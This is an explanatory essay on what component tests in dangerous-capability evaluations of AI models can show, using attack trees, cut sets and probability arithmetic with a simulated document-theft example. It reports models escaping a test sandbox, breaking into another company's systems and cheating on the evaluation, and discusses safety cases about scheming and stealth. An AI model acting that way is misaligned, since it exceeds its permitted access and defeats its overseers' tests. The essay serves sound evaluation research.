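# What component test results can and cannot show about an AI model's dangerous capabilities

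## Component tests and the claims that rest on them

AI developers, government institutes and independent laboratories use dangerous capability evaluations to test whether new AI models could help cause serious harm, such as a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. The tests rarely attempt the harm itself. Evaluators describe how it could happen, split it into steps, and test the model on some of those steps in a safe setting. They then use the scores to draw conclusions about the whole process. If the model does badly enough, its developer may conclude that it could not cause the harm and release it without special safeguards. If it does well, the developer adds safeguards, restricts access or tests further.

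A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. A decomposition is the list of steps into which evaluators split the harmful goal, and a component test tests one of those steps alone. Many authors call this a "proxy task" instead, often because the model is actually given a harmless stand-in for the dangerous step. End-to-end ability is the ability to reach the final goal from the start, without the tester supplying anything along the way. In component tests, the tester does supply things. For example, testing only the third step of a plan requires giving the model the results of the first two.

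### Why evaluators test steps

The most obvious reason to test components is that testing the full capability can be dangerous. Nobody can responsibly have a model build a biological weapon to see whether it works. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes safe tasks that track the dangerous ability, such as basic questions about weapon development. Computer attacks seem easier to rehearse because evaluators can build a fake network, but the model must not be able to escape it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Carter Musheno, who recounts the episode in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS,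 argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after such containment failures they should not.

Testing the full extent of a risk often raises legal as well as safety problems, for both weapons and offensive cyber operations, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report on practice among AI developers by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Larger tests also take more time and resources. The report estimates that comparing models on automated benchmarks takes days, and testing one critical ability takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Exercises that simulate a large part of an attack, often with human volunteers, require so many resources that developers may not be able to run them for every model.

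Testing the steps separately also gives earlier warning. A model that can almost carry out a whole attack scores zero on it, as does a model that is far from able to, but scores on the steps can tell them apart. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to split hard challenges into component skills and award partial credit for this purpose. Clymer and colleagues use component tasks and easier versions of tasks to estimate a "margin of safety", the distance between what a model can do now and the dangerous ability.

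Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, dispute how much warning component tests give. Early warning requires that the lesser abilities appear before the dangerous one, and that the gap is long enough for the next round of tests to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart find poor support for either assumption. Better methods for drawing out a model's abilities could raise the lesser and the dangerous abilities at once. Their objection is strong against forecasts about the next model, but what a failed step shows about the model being tested is a separate question.

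Stand-ins are convenient, but somebody must show that they resemble the real thing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a numerical way to do this. Researchers score how similar tasks are to each other, then extend a finding from proxy tasks to less similar ones only if the proxies first predict well within a similarity range fixed in advance. Its example of predicting well is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25. R² is the share of the variation in one set of results that another set accounts for, so proxies could meet that threshold and still leave most of the variation unexplained. That may be good enough to rank tasks, but it is weak evidence that a harm cannot happen.

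### From a threat model to a decision

Testing should start from the decision it will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) puts that decision first, followed by the threat model, the capabilities that matter for it, and the threshold at which a capability becomes dangerous. In its example, a decision-maker must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries about software developers who work at critical infrastructure sites and have no security training. These insiders already know how to program and know the site, so the test plan can leave out general programming skill and outside research on the target. The critical capability that remains is moving from one computer in the network to more important ones while still being able to run malicious code. The paper suggests setting the threshold at doing this with a high probability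 that standard security products will not detect it.

They ask evaluators to agree on such thresholds while designing the tests, because disagreement about them is much worse once the scores are in. They also advise evaluators to be selective and test the abilities that hold attackers back, the hardest parts of the work, or the parts that would let an attacker operate at scale. This is sensible advice for a limited budget, but it means that a typical set of component tests covers only some steps of the decomposition. Leaving out the other steps relies on someone's judgement that they are easy or unimportant.

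Each link in the chain depends on its own assumption. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) state these assumptions explicitly for cyberattacks. Each of their threat models has an actor, a way of doing harm and a target, for example a technically able non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They use decomposition to turn a broad claim ("no unacceptable cyber risk") into narrower claims, which works only if the list of narrower claims is complete. They use substitution to replace a claim about the real world with a claim about a test, so that "performs poorly at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "fails this set of vulnerability tasks". This works only if the tasks and test conditions represent real ones. Goemans and colleagues include both conditions in the argument as claims that need evidence,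 whereas people making less formal arguments tend to leave them unstated.

Meta's published safety policy, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, acknowledges that the pathway to a catastrophe involves much besides the AI model, and describes Meta's test scenarios as "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway". The paper suggests that Meta spell out the individual steps with tools such as event trees or fault trees, which are diagrams of how events combine into an accident. Doing so would help show whether the part under test really is essential. If it is, a model that cannot do it cannot help anyone along that pathway, but if it is only common, the model might still help someone who can do without that part.

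The last step in the chain is to apply a rule to a test score. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability levels at which misuse could occur and maps each to a measurable score. The argument is that a model below that score lacks the capabilities misuse requires and so needs no mitigations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biological tests similarly, with one set of evaluations for the "High" level and another for "Critical".

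### A model acting alone, or a person with its help

A score means little until one knows whose ability the claim concerns. Sometimes it concerns a model acting alone. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests on proxy tasks indicated Gemini did not have enough of both. Six outside reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing this argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise its clarity and the quality of the tests. They also conclude that DeepMind had not established that severe harm requires such stealth, which tests of stealth cannot show.

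More often the claim concerns a person whom the model helps. Musheno, in the CSIS guide, compares the means of causing harm to a ladder. Every actor already has some rungs, such as money, training, materials or staff, and a model adds others. The same model can therefore leave a novice far short of the top and take a well-equipped laboratory all the way there. Studies of such claims have to measure what people can do with the model's help. In one study that he cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, the models of mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Newer models might do better, but the two results are a reason for caution about inferring from success on a written step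 that someone could complete the whole procedure.

If a model fails at one step in a component test, that failure is more likely to stop the model acting alone than a person using it, because the person may do that step unaided or hire someone who can. But the claim about a person is easier to support in another respect. Barnett and Thiergart point out that for misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, while a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

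### The inability claim

An inability claim is a claim that a model could not cause a given harm even with no safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues describe such a system as "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting", including on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control claim, by contrast, depends on the restrictions around the system. If the AI system is a robber and the harm is the theft of a diamond, they explain, an inability claim is like saying that the robber is an infant, while a control claim is like saying that the robber is in jail. Inability claims usually appear inside a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how an inability claim breaks down into a number of capability red lines, each with evidence that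 the system has not crossed it.

Clymer and colleagues give the standard argument for such a claim six premises:

1. A red team, a group that looks for ways to do harm as an attacker would, has identified the strategies by which users or the AI systems themselves could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the systems.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that systems unable to do the tasks are also unable to carry out those strategies.
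3. The systems cannot do the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training for exactly those tasks, for example on demonstrations by humans.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the systems have at the tasks.
5. The systems will stay unable to do the tasks for as long as they are in use, even as they learn or as people modify them.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with the users and with the AI systems.

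The third and fourth premises ensure that a failure is real, and the fifth extends that finding over time. The inference from failing a step to failing the whole task depends mainly on the second premise, while the first and sixth guard against strategies that nobody thought of. Clymer and colleagues expect the red team to miss some strategies, so they require only that it be competitive.

One of their illustrations shows how hard the second premise is to satisfy. The unacceptable outcome is AI systems acquiring destructive power on their own. The strategy is to survive and replicate on the internet at a profit until they have built up large funds. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They offer this only as an example of the workflow, but taken literally, a system that fails the task may still earn money somewhere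 else, so the failure does not block the strategy. A system that passes has shown only that it can open an account, and none of the six premises covers that case.

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments of this type as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as systems become more capable. This expectation has partly come true. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, a level it labels CB-1. Anthropic still judges, with some uncertainty, that the model does not reach the higher level, CB-2, because it cannot functionally replace rare expert talent, "the limiting factor" in developing novel weapons.

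### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three ways in which developers gather evidence for such judgements. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that evaluators have already examined. If the new model is broadly weaker than a model that was safe without safeguards, or about as strong as one whose safeguards it will share, its developer can treat the risk as acceptable. Anthropic relies partly on this reasoning in its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. It found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations, and no improvement on several of the weaknesses that had previously counted against CB-2.

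A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can get people past a bottleneck, a step that experts believe now stops them from causing the harm. If the model cannot, the developer infers that people still cannot cause the harm. For example, if novices lack laboratory skill, evaluators check whether the model can get them through laboratory protocols. Anthropic's appeal to rare expert talent is an argument of this kind. Component tests matter most in these assessments, because the whole conclusion can rest on the model lacking a single ability.

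A threat simulation assessment runs through a long stretch of the scenario. Novices might attempt a core sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, so evaluators can compare how often each group succeeds. For computer attacks, the model itself might have to build a full attack chain in a test environment. The great advantage of such a simulation over the cheaper methods is that it can support a conclusion of low risk without assuming which steps are bottlenecks. However, the Forum warns against reading too much into a negative result, which may come from a small sample or a slightly wrong scenario.

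Developers would ideally use comparison, bottleneck tests and simulation in that order. Comparison is usually enough for models well behind the frontier. Where it is not, evaluators look for a bottleneck that the model fails to remove. If they find none, they use simulation to estimate the size of the risk and judge the proposed safeguards. The Forum presents this sequence as a conceptual framework. In practice, developers run different assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them, and bottleneck tests are not always clearly distinct from simulations.

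### A protected document

A small example is enough to show how the inferences work. Evaluators build a simulated company network and place an agent in it, an AI model that can act through software tools. The agent must obtain a protected document. It works alone, with no safeguards on the model and no person to help. The evaluators map one route to the document, a route being a set of steps that together reach the goal:

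- A: find an account
- B: raise its permissions
- C: reach the file server
- D: copy the file

They write a component test for each step. The test of B starts the agent with an ordinary account, the test of C with an account that has high enough permissions, and the test of D on the file server. An end-to-end test would start the agent outside with none of this access and count the run as a success only if the agent got the document.

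If the agent passes all four component tests, does it follow that it could obtain the document from scratch? If it passes A, C and D but fails B on every attempt, does it follow that it could not obtain the document?

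## The logic of passing and failing a step

Neither conclusion follows from the four scores alone. The evaluators have mapped one route to the document, but the scores don't show whether other routes exist, or whether completing the four steps in order would be enough to get the document. The evaluators have to write down how the steps relate to the goal before they can work out what a pass or a failure implies.

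### Routes and steps

Security engineers have a standard notation for how the steps of an attack combine, called an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. Any one of the alternatives below an OR node is enough, while the attacker must meet every requirement below an AND node. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. These four options sit under an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination. Once the analyst has marked every entry at the bottom as possible or impossible, those markings determine the rest of the tree. A goal above an OR is impossible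 only if all its alternatives are impossible, while a goal above an AND is impossible if any one requirement is.

Fault trees follow the same logic. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the analyst starts from an undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and works backwards to its causes.

Now suppose that the company with the protected document also keeps backup copies on another machine, and that somebody forgot to restrict access to one of them. Any ordinary account can open it. This adds a step to the map:

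- E: read the unprotected backup copy

Route 1 is still A, B, C, D. Route 2 is A, then E. If each list of steps is complete, the agent can obtain the document exactly when it can do

(A and B and C and D) or (A and E).

If an agent cannot do B, the first bracket is false, but the second is unaffected. So the agent that passed A, C and D but failed B may still be able to get the document if it can do E, which nobody tested.

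Schneier's second example is an attack tree for reading an email encrypted with PGP, a popular encryption program. One branch is breaking the encryption. The attacker can also capture the screen while the recipient reads the message, record the passphrase as the recipient types it, or take the private key from the recipient's computer. If evaluators found that a model could not break the encryption, they would learn something about its mathematical ability but almost nothing about whether it could read the email. Most people would call breaking the encryption the hardest step, but testing the hardest step is good advice only when the attacker cannot avoid that step.

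The same tree can hold prices instead of yes and no. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest alternative, and an AND node costs the sum of its requirements. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner pays the bribed employee more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the price of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the cost of hiring thugs to make threats. Similarly, when a model fails a component test, the goal becomes as hard as the easiest remaining route.

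### Needed on its route, but not for the goal

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, calls a step like B an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. His example is a house fire that investigators conclude was caused by a short circuit. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. The set was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire.

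B is an INUS condition. Raising an account's permissions does not by itself produce the document, so B is insufficient. Route 1 does not work without B, so B is a necessary part of that route. Route 1 is sufficient if no step is missing and each step leads to the next, and it is unnecessary because route 2 exists. C and D are INUS conditions for the same reasons.

A is an unavoidable step because it lies on both routes, and an agent that cannot find an account cannot start either one. Mackie points out that a condition in every minimal sufficient set is necessary for the result, though he still calls it an INUS condition.

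If there is more than one route to a harm, a model may be able to cause it without being able to pass every component test. People often assume that the model must be able to pass them all, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, ask developers to defend this assumption openly, since one unanticipated path undoes the safety argument. They think evaluators might be able to justify it for misuse by people, provided the evaluators understand the routes as well as the attackers do. They do not see how anyone could justify it for an AI system acting alone, which might cause the harm in ways a human would not, without being competent at the proxy tasks.

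Mackie adds that a part can be necessary within its set and still be replaceable, because something else could serve the same purpose alongside the same other parts. Suppose the account the agent finds at step A happens to belong to an administrator. The agent can then go straight to C. An agent with an ordinary account still needs B on route 1, but an administrator account takes the place of B. This gives a third route, which is easy to overlook when mapping the routes because it looks like route 1 with a step removed.

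Mackie also notes that people naturally say "nothing but X will do" to mean that X is necessary, although the phrase literally means only that nothing else is sufficient. To conclude from the literal meaning that X is necessary, he has to assume that the result, if it happens, always has some sufficient condition. The ambiguity is greater when evaluators consult experts, because an expert who says that an intruder needs administrator rights may mean that no other way exists, or only that she does not know of one.

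A map with more branches may contain no unavoidable step. *Attack trees*, by Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues, also uses the theft of a document as its example, in this case from a building. The thief can bribe an employee, blackmail an employee, or go in and take the document. Going in requires unlocking the door (with a stolen key or by force), deactivating the alarm, passing through the door and taking the document. The tree gives six possible attacks, counting two orders for the alarm and the door. No action appears in all six, so a thief who could not get through the door, deactivate the alarm or pick up the document could still bribe an employee.

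### Cut sets

Failing one step rules out reaching the goal only if that step is unavoidable, but failing several steps can rule it out even if each one is avoidable on its own. Reliability engineering has terms for this. Rausand's lecture slides, *Structure Analysis*, define a path set as a set of components that keeps the system working if all of them work, and a cut set as a set of components that stops the system if all of them fail. Either kind of set is minimal if it would no longer qualify after losing any member. In component tests, a working component corresponds to a step the agent can do, and a working system corresponds to an agent that can reach the goal. The minimal path sets are then the routes to the goal, and a cut set is a set of steps that blocks every route if the agent fails all of them.

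A cut set in the document example must include at least one step from each route. Route 1 consists of A, B, C and D, and route 2 consists of A and E. Step A is in both routes, so {A} is a cut set. A cut set without A must include E to cover route 2 and one of B, C or D to cover route 1, which gives {B, E}, {C, E} and {D, E}. Neither {B} nor {B, C, D} is a cut set, because both leave route 2 open, even though an agent that failed all three tests would look incapable from its scores.

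The cut sets give a second way to write the same condition. The agent can obtain the document exactly when it can do

A and (B or E) and (C or E) and (D or E).

Rausand shows that the two forms are equivalent for any coherent structure, meaning one where every part matters and gaining a part never does harm. The form with routes is convenient for proving ability, since one complete route is enough, while the form with cut sets lets us prove inability by finding a single bracket in which the agent fails everything.

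Evaluators can find cut sets by eye on a small map, but on larger ones the task becomes computationally hard. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* proves that finding the smallest set of security measures that would guarantee a system's safety is equivalent to the "minimum hitting set" problem, which is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from every list. Evaluators with a limited budget face the same problem when they look for the fewest steps whose failure would block every route. In the building example the smallest answer has three steps, because a failure at the building blocks every route only if the model also fails separate tests of bribery and blackmail.

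Fault tree terms can be confusing when applied to an attack. The top event in a fault tree is the harm, and NASA uses "cut set" for a combination of basic events that causes it. In an attack, a cut set is a route to the harm. NASA's handbook calls the sets that would block the harm "minimal path sets" and suggests "minimal prevention sets" as a more descriptive name. A safety engineer and a reliability engineer could therefore agree that a model "fails a cut set" but mean very different things.

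Evaluators can use another of Rausand's definitions to decide what to test next. A component is critical when, given the states of the other components, the system works if and only if that component does. B is critical when the agent can do A, C and D but not E. In the example, the agent passed A, C and D but failed B, so the critical step is E. Retesting B may correct a mistake about B, but it provides no information about E.

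Some thresholds depend on a total score rather than a chain of steps. *INUS Conditions and Justification*, an analysis of an argument about compulsory schooling, discusses a six-question test in which five right answers count as mastery. Seven of the 64 possible patterns of right and wrong answers show mastery, and the paper points out that a pupil need not get any particular question right to reach it. Any two wrong answers are enough to miss it, so every pair of questions is a cut set. A benchmark that counts a capability as present above a certain score works the same way, so a model's failure on one striking task in it proves very little about whether the model has the capability.

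### What each result supports

The table below combines the two results in the example with the two kinds of step. The lower row assumes that the agent failed because it lacks the ability.

| Result | The step is avoidable | The step is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passed every test | It can do each step as tested. Whether it can reach the goal stays open. | It can do each step as tested, including one that any able agent needs. Whether it can reach the goal stays open. |
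| The agent failed one test | It cannot use the routes that contain this step. Whether it can reach the goal depends on the other routes. | It cannot reach the goal. |

Failing B belongs in the lower left cell and failing A in the lower right. The inference in the lower right is deductive. Any agent that can obtain the document can do A, so an agent that cannot do A cannot obtain the document. The same reasoning applies to failing a whole cut set, such as B and E, because obtaining the document requires at least one of them, even though neither one is required individually.

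The upper row is weaker because an agent that can do A may still be unable to get the document, even though any agent that can get the document can do A. Clymer and colleagues say that developers can easily show that a system has a dangerous capability by demonstrating that it performs an array of proxy tasks, and that showing the lack of one is harder because systems might not reveal what they can do. This is right for a capability that a single task can exhibit. When the dangerous capability is a whole route, the proxy tasks also have to cover that route, and somebody has to argue that an agent that can do each part can do the whole. An agent could pass every component test and still lack the end-to-end ability for three reasons.

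The evaluators may have left out a step. The test of C, for example, tells the agent which file server to reach. An agent starting from outside would have to find that out for itself, but nobody listed this as a step. Pinchinat and colleagues have a notation for this situation. Alongside the ordinary AND, they introduce a "weak AND" for a goal whose listed steps are all necessary but may not be enough. Most decompositions of a harmful goal are weak ANDs, whether or not the evaluators draw them that way. In the paper's example, an intruder switches off the power to disable the alarms, but a backup supply soon turns them on again. A list of the intruder's own actions would not show this. Pinchinat and colleagues argue that analysts should check an attack tree against a model of the actual system, which can show both the attacks missing from the tree and the listed attacks that would not work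 there.

Passing the test of each step also doesn't show that an agent can connect the steps. An agent that passes the test of A has found an account, but not necessarily one like the account supplied in the test of B. If it tends to find accounts that the company has locked down, it can pass both tests and still fail to get from A to B. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how to make such a gap visible. Its worked example includes the claim that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims, one for each activity involved, support this claim but do not together imply that the developer would finish within seven days. The argument becomes valid only when the developer adds a side-claim that the activities follow one another without delay, which a reviewer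 can then challenge directly. Similarly, a claim that an agent has end-to-end ability because it passed A, B, C and D needs a side-claim that the agent's own result at each step is good enough to start the next one.

A pass usually means that the agent succeeded often enough, not every time, so an agent that passes every step may still often fail the whole route. If it succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time and the outcomes are independent, it completes all four about 41% of the time. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents stay within their permissions, tests whether an agent can select the right skill for a request and then use that skill within its bounds. It tests the two stages on separate sets of requests and supplies the correct skill at the second. The product of the two scores is below 15% for all ten models. *FORTIS* calls this an optimistic upper bound, since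 an agent that picked the wrong skill would carry the error forward. But multiplying the scores also assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the other, so the product could instead be too low. If an agent scores 50% at each stage, the product is 25%, but the share of requests on which it succeeds at both could be anything from none to half.

Running the whole task from the start avoids all three problems for a success, but makes a failure harder to interpret. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of AI agents on long security tasks, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing things it had obtained earlier in a task, but in most cases it had not reached the point of having anything to reuse. The study therefore recommends reporting both the final success rate and how the agent did once it reached the relevant point. If an agent never finds an account in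 an end-to-end run of the document task, it has not attempted B, so the run does not count as a failure of B.

### A failed step as evidence

The lower row of the table applies only if evaluators know whether the step is avoidable, and they seldom do. The template by Goemans and colleagues allows for this uncertainty. Evaluators may defend a component test by arguing either that it resembles the necessary steps in the risk model or that it strongly predicts success at the essential tasks, and prediction comes in degrees. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes most dangerous capability evaluations as a calculation with probabilities. Evaluators draw a graph of how capabilities depend on one another, choose tasks that measure them, turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task, and combine these into a probability that it has the dangerous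 capability. The paper adds that in most cases evaluators do not do all of this explicitly.

An example with invented numbers shows what the calculation depends on. Before testing B, the evaluators think there is a 30% chance that the agent can obtain the document. If it can't, there is a 90% chance that it will fail the test of B. If it can do B, there is a 5% chance that it will fail anyway, which is the rate of false failures. The calculation also depends on how many of the agents that can obtain the document do so without being able to do B, for instance by reading the backup copy. These agents always fail the test.

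Suppose evaluators test 2,000 agents that all looked the same to them beforehand. Of these, 600 are able and 1,400 are unable, and 1,260 of the unable ones fail the test of B. If B is unavoidable, all 600 able agents can do B, and only 30 of them fail, by accident. Able agents are then 30 of the 1,290 failures, or about 2%. If 20% of the able agents manage without B, those 120 fail because they can't do B, and 24 of the other 480 fail by accident, so able agents are 144 of the 1,404 failures, or about 10%. If half of the able agents manage without B, able agents are 315 of the 1,575 failures, or 20%.

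| Able agents that manage without B | Chance of ability after failing B | The same, with no false failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 2% | 0% |
| 20% | about 10% | about 9% |
| 50% | 20% | about 19% |

The right-hand column shows what perfect testing of B would achieve. Better testing helps a lot if B is unavoidable, but more runs cannot replace an argument that it is. If B is unavoidable, a second, independent test with the same false-failure rate would cut the chance of ability from about 2% to about 0.1%. If 20% of able agents get round B, the second test would cut it only from 10% to about 9%. Further tests would not take it lower, because the 120 agents that do not need B are able but fail every time.

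Testing E does much better. Suppose that every able agent without B uses the backup copy, that the test of E has the same false-failure rate, and that 90% of the unable agents fail it too. Of the 120 able agents that lack B, only 6 fail both tests. Even if all 24 that failed B by accident also fail E, only 30 of the 1,164 agents that fail both tests are able, which is under 3%. Barrett and colleagues give the general rule, which they take from work on assurance in other industries. A second piece of evidence strengthens a claim most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone, but not if the claim were also true. A failure on E fits this rule because an unable agent would be expected to fail, while an able agent that merely lacked B would probably pass. A repeat of the B test fits it only for agents that failed the first time by accident.

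The same arithmetic can start from the confidence a decision needs and work back to the argument that would support it. If the developer wants less than a 5% chance that an agent is able despite a failure, and the other numbers stay the same, then the share of able agents that get round B must be at most about 6%. Evaluators have to support that figure with evidence about networks, backups and the habits of system administrators.

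A low final probability that an agent is able can also make a test look more informative than it was. Barrett and colleagues warn that confidence in a claim may be high after the evidence because it was high before, so they also look at the change. The simplest measure subtracts the earlier probability from the later one. In the example, the evaluators start 70% sure that the agent is unable. Failing B raises this by about 28 percentage points if B is unavoidable, by 20 if a fifth of able agents avoid it, and by 10 if half do. If the evaluators had started 95% sure, they would have finished 97% sure even with half of able agents avoiding B, but the test would have added only two points.

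None of these figures deserves much weight on its own. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and one positively. The creators of the method that Barrett and colleagues use advise treating its results as comparisons, because the absolute values mean little. Confidence also falls quickly as an argument gets longer. In a fragment with seven parts that all have to hold, Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. Even the short argument from a failure on B has three parts: the test represents the real step, the failure is real, and B is unavoidable. If they are independent, 95% overall requires about 98.3% in each. The comparison between retesting B and testing E is more reliable than the percentages, and it holds for other starting points as long as able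 agents are clearly more likely to get round B than to fail its test by accident.

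## How to tell whether a step is unavoidable

Failing a component test rules out a harm only if the tested step is unavoidable, a condition that Barnett and Thiergart place on every proxy task. They distinguish it from the assumption that the evaluators have considered every way a system could do damage. Either can be false while the other is true. Evaluators who test only for network intrusion overlook a kind of attack if the agent could also email an employee and ask for the document. Evaluators who do consider network intrusion may wrongly treat raising permissions as essential because they don't know about the backup copy, so an agent that fails their test might still get the document.

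Barnett and Thiergart see a way to defend the condition for human misuse but not for an AI system acting alone. For human misuse, evaluators have to know the routes that human attackers know. That is demanding, particularly when the attacker might be a state with large resources, but it is a definite standard. Attackers learn from other people, investigators write up what attackers did, and many experts spend their careers studying them. With an autonomous system, evaluators have no comparable group to match. The system may notice routes that people miss, or succeed in a way no person would try, such as checking a million files for one careless setting.

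The two cases overlap, because an attacker can ask a capable model to propose ways in. A claim about misuse therefore has to cover the routes that the attacker and the model could find together. But some claims about autonomous systems are easier to defend than Barnett and Thiergart's general verdict implies. Suppose the company encrypts the document and every copy of it, and the only key sits in a device that works only when an employee presses a button. Any agent, human or not, then has to get that button pressed or find a copy that somebody has already decrypted. A step is unavoidable for an AI system if the way the target is built forces it on everyone, but it may not be if it only seems unavoidable because people have always worked that way.

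Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions with their justifications, have outside experts review them, and halt development where the justifications are inadequate. They say little about how developers should justify an assumption. There does not seem to be a standard procedure, but evaluators can assemble a reasonable one from several checks, some borrowed from ecology and software testing.

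### What the step contributes

Evaluators should first write down what the step contributes to the goal, leaving out how anyone would do it. In the document example, step A (find an account) lies on both mapped routes, so it is unavoidable on the map, but the real network may have a route that skips it. Suppose the component test asks the agent to guess a weak password. Guessing is easy to avoid, because the agent might find a password in an old file. "Find an account" covers both methods. "Get the network to accept the agent as a legitimate user" covers more, including a login page that lets guests in.

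A broader description of a step is more likely to be true of every route, but it is harder to test, because evaluators have to show that the agent fails at every way of doing the step. The step "get hold of a copy of the document" is certainly unavoidable, because it is the goal, but it can only be tested end to end. Evaluators need a description broad enough to cover every route and narrow enough to test separately. A mistake to look for is changing the description partway through the argument. For example, evaluators might argue that the agent needs an account, test only whether it can guess a password, and conclude that it cannot get an account.

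With the contribution written down, they can ask what else might supply it:

- A tool might. Programs exist that try lists of leaked passwords automatically, so an agent that is bad at guessing may only need to run one.
- The agent might buy it. Criminals sell working accounts.
- A helper might. An employee who believes the request is genuine can forward the document, and then nobody has to log in at all.
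- A second AI model might be good at the step that the first one fails.
- The environment might supply it without anyone intending to, for instance if the agent's own instructions contain a password that somebody left there for another purpose.

Which of these options count depends on the threat model. The agent in the example works alone and has no money, so it cannot buy an account, and the evaluators can rule that option out. They should record that their conclusion depends on those two conditions. If the agent later gets a payment card, the step may become avoidable even though neither the agent nor the network has changed.

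The Frontier Model Forum lists several of these substitutes among the weaknesses of bottleneck assessments. One is that experts may choose the wrong bottleneck, since they work largely from historical precedent, which shows what stopped people in the past. The Forum's example is thinking up new biological threats, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that fails tests of this ability may still contribute to the harm in ways that nobody evaluated.

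Bottleneck test results can also go out of date, because a model that fails with today's tools may pass with tools that appear a few months later. The Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating a result as valid for a limited time and setting a date for reassessment. The claim that a step is unavoidable can go out of date too, because a new tool may open a route that skips the step.

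The Forum also notes that these assessments usually examine one model at a time. Suppose one model is good at ideas but poor at carrying them out in detail, and another is the reverse. Each fails a bottleneck test, but a person who uses both may pass. In the document example, one agent might pass A, C and D and fail B, while another passes only B. Neither can complete route 1 alone, but together they can do every step. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the failed test and letting the agent use the best publicly available models. If it still fails, the result is evidence about what someone could do with this model and the others on the market, which is closer to what a claim about misuse needs.

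The Forum recommends that developers use data from threat simulations to work out which scores on a bottleneck test correspond to real success. The same data can also show that a supposed bottleneck is avoidable. If a model failed the bottleneck test but people using it still did much better in the simulation, they must have got past the bottleneck some other way.

### Past cases and other people's maps

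One case in which somebody reached the goal without the step refutes the claim that the step is unavoidable, provided the target was built in a similar way, but no number of cases that include the step can prove the claim. Evaluators should therefore search incident reports, court records and accident investigations for exceptions, and distrust a search that collects only typical cases.

The "cyber kill chain", a well-known decomposition in computer security, ran into this problem. Eric Hutchins, Michael Cloppert and Rohan Amin, of the defence company Lockheed Martin, set it out in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They divided an intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, preparing a malicious file, delivering it, exploiting a weakness, installing software, establishing remote control, and doing what the intruder came to do. They argued that an intruder has to get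 through every stage, so stopping any one of them stops the intrusion. But Paul Pols, in *The Unified Kill Chain* (2017), argues from case studies that attackers can skip stages or go through them in a different order. Someone who logs in with a stolen password needs no malicious file, and an employee who abuses her own account already has access.

The kill chain still describes the attacks that Hutchins and his colleagues studied, which were persistent campaigns using malicious email attachments. It can also help defenders when its stages are avoidable, because blocking a common stage stops some attackers and delays the others. But a model's failure at a stage that most attackers go through doesn't show that the model could not cause a harm, because the stage can still be avoided.

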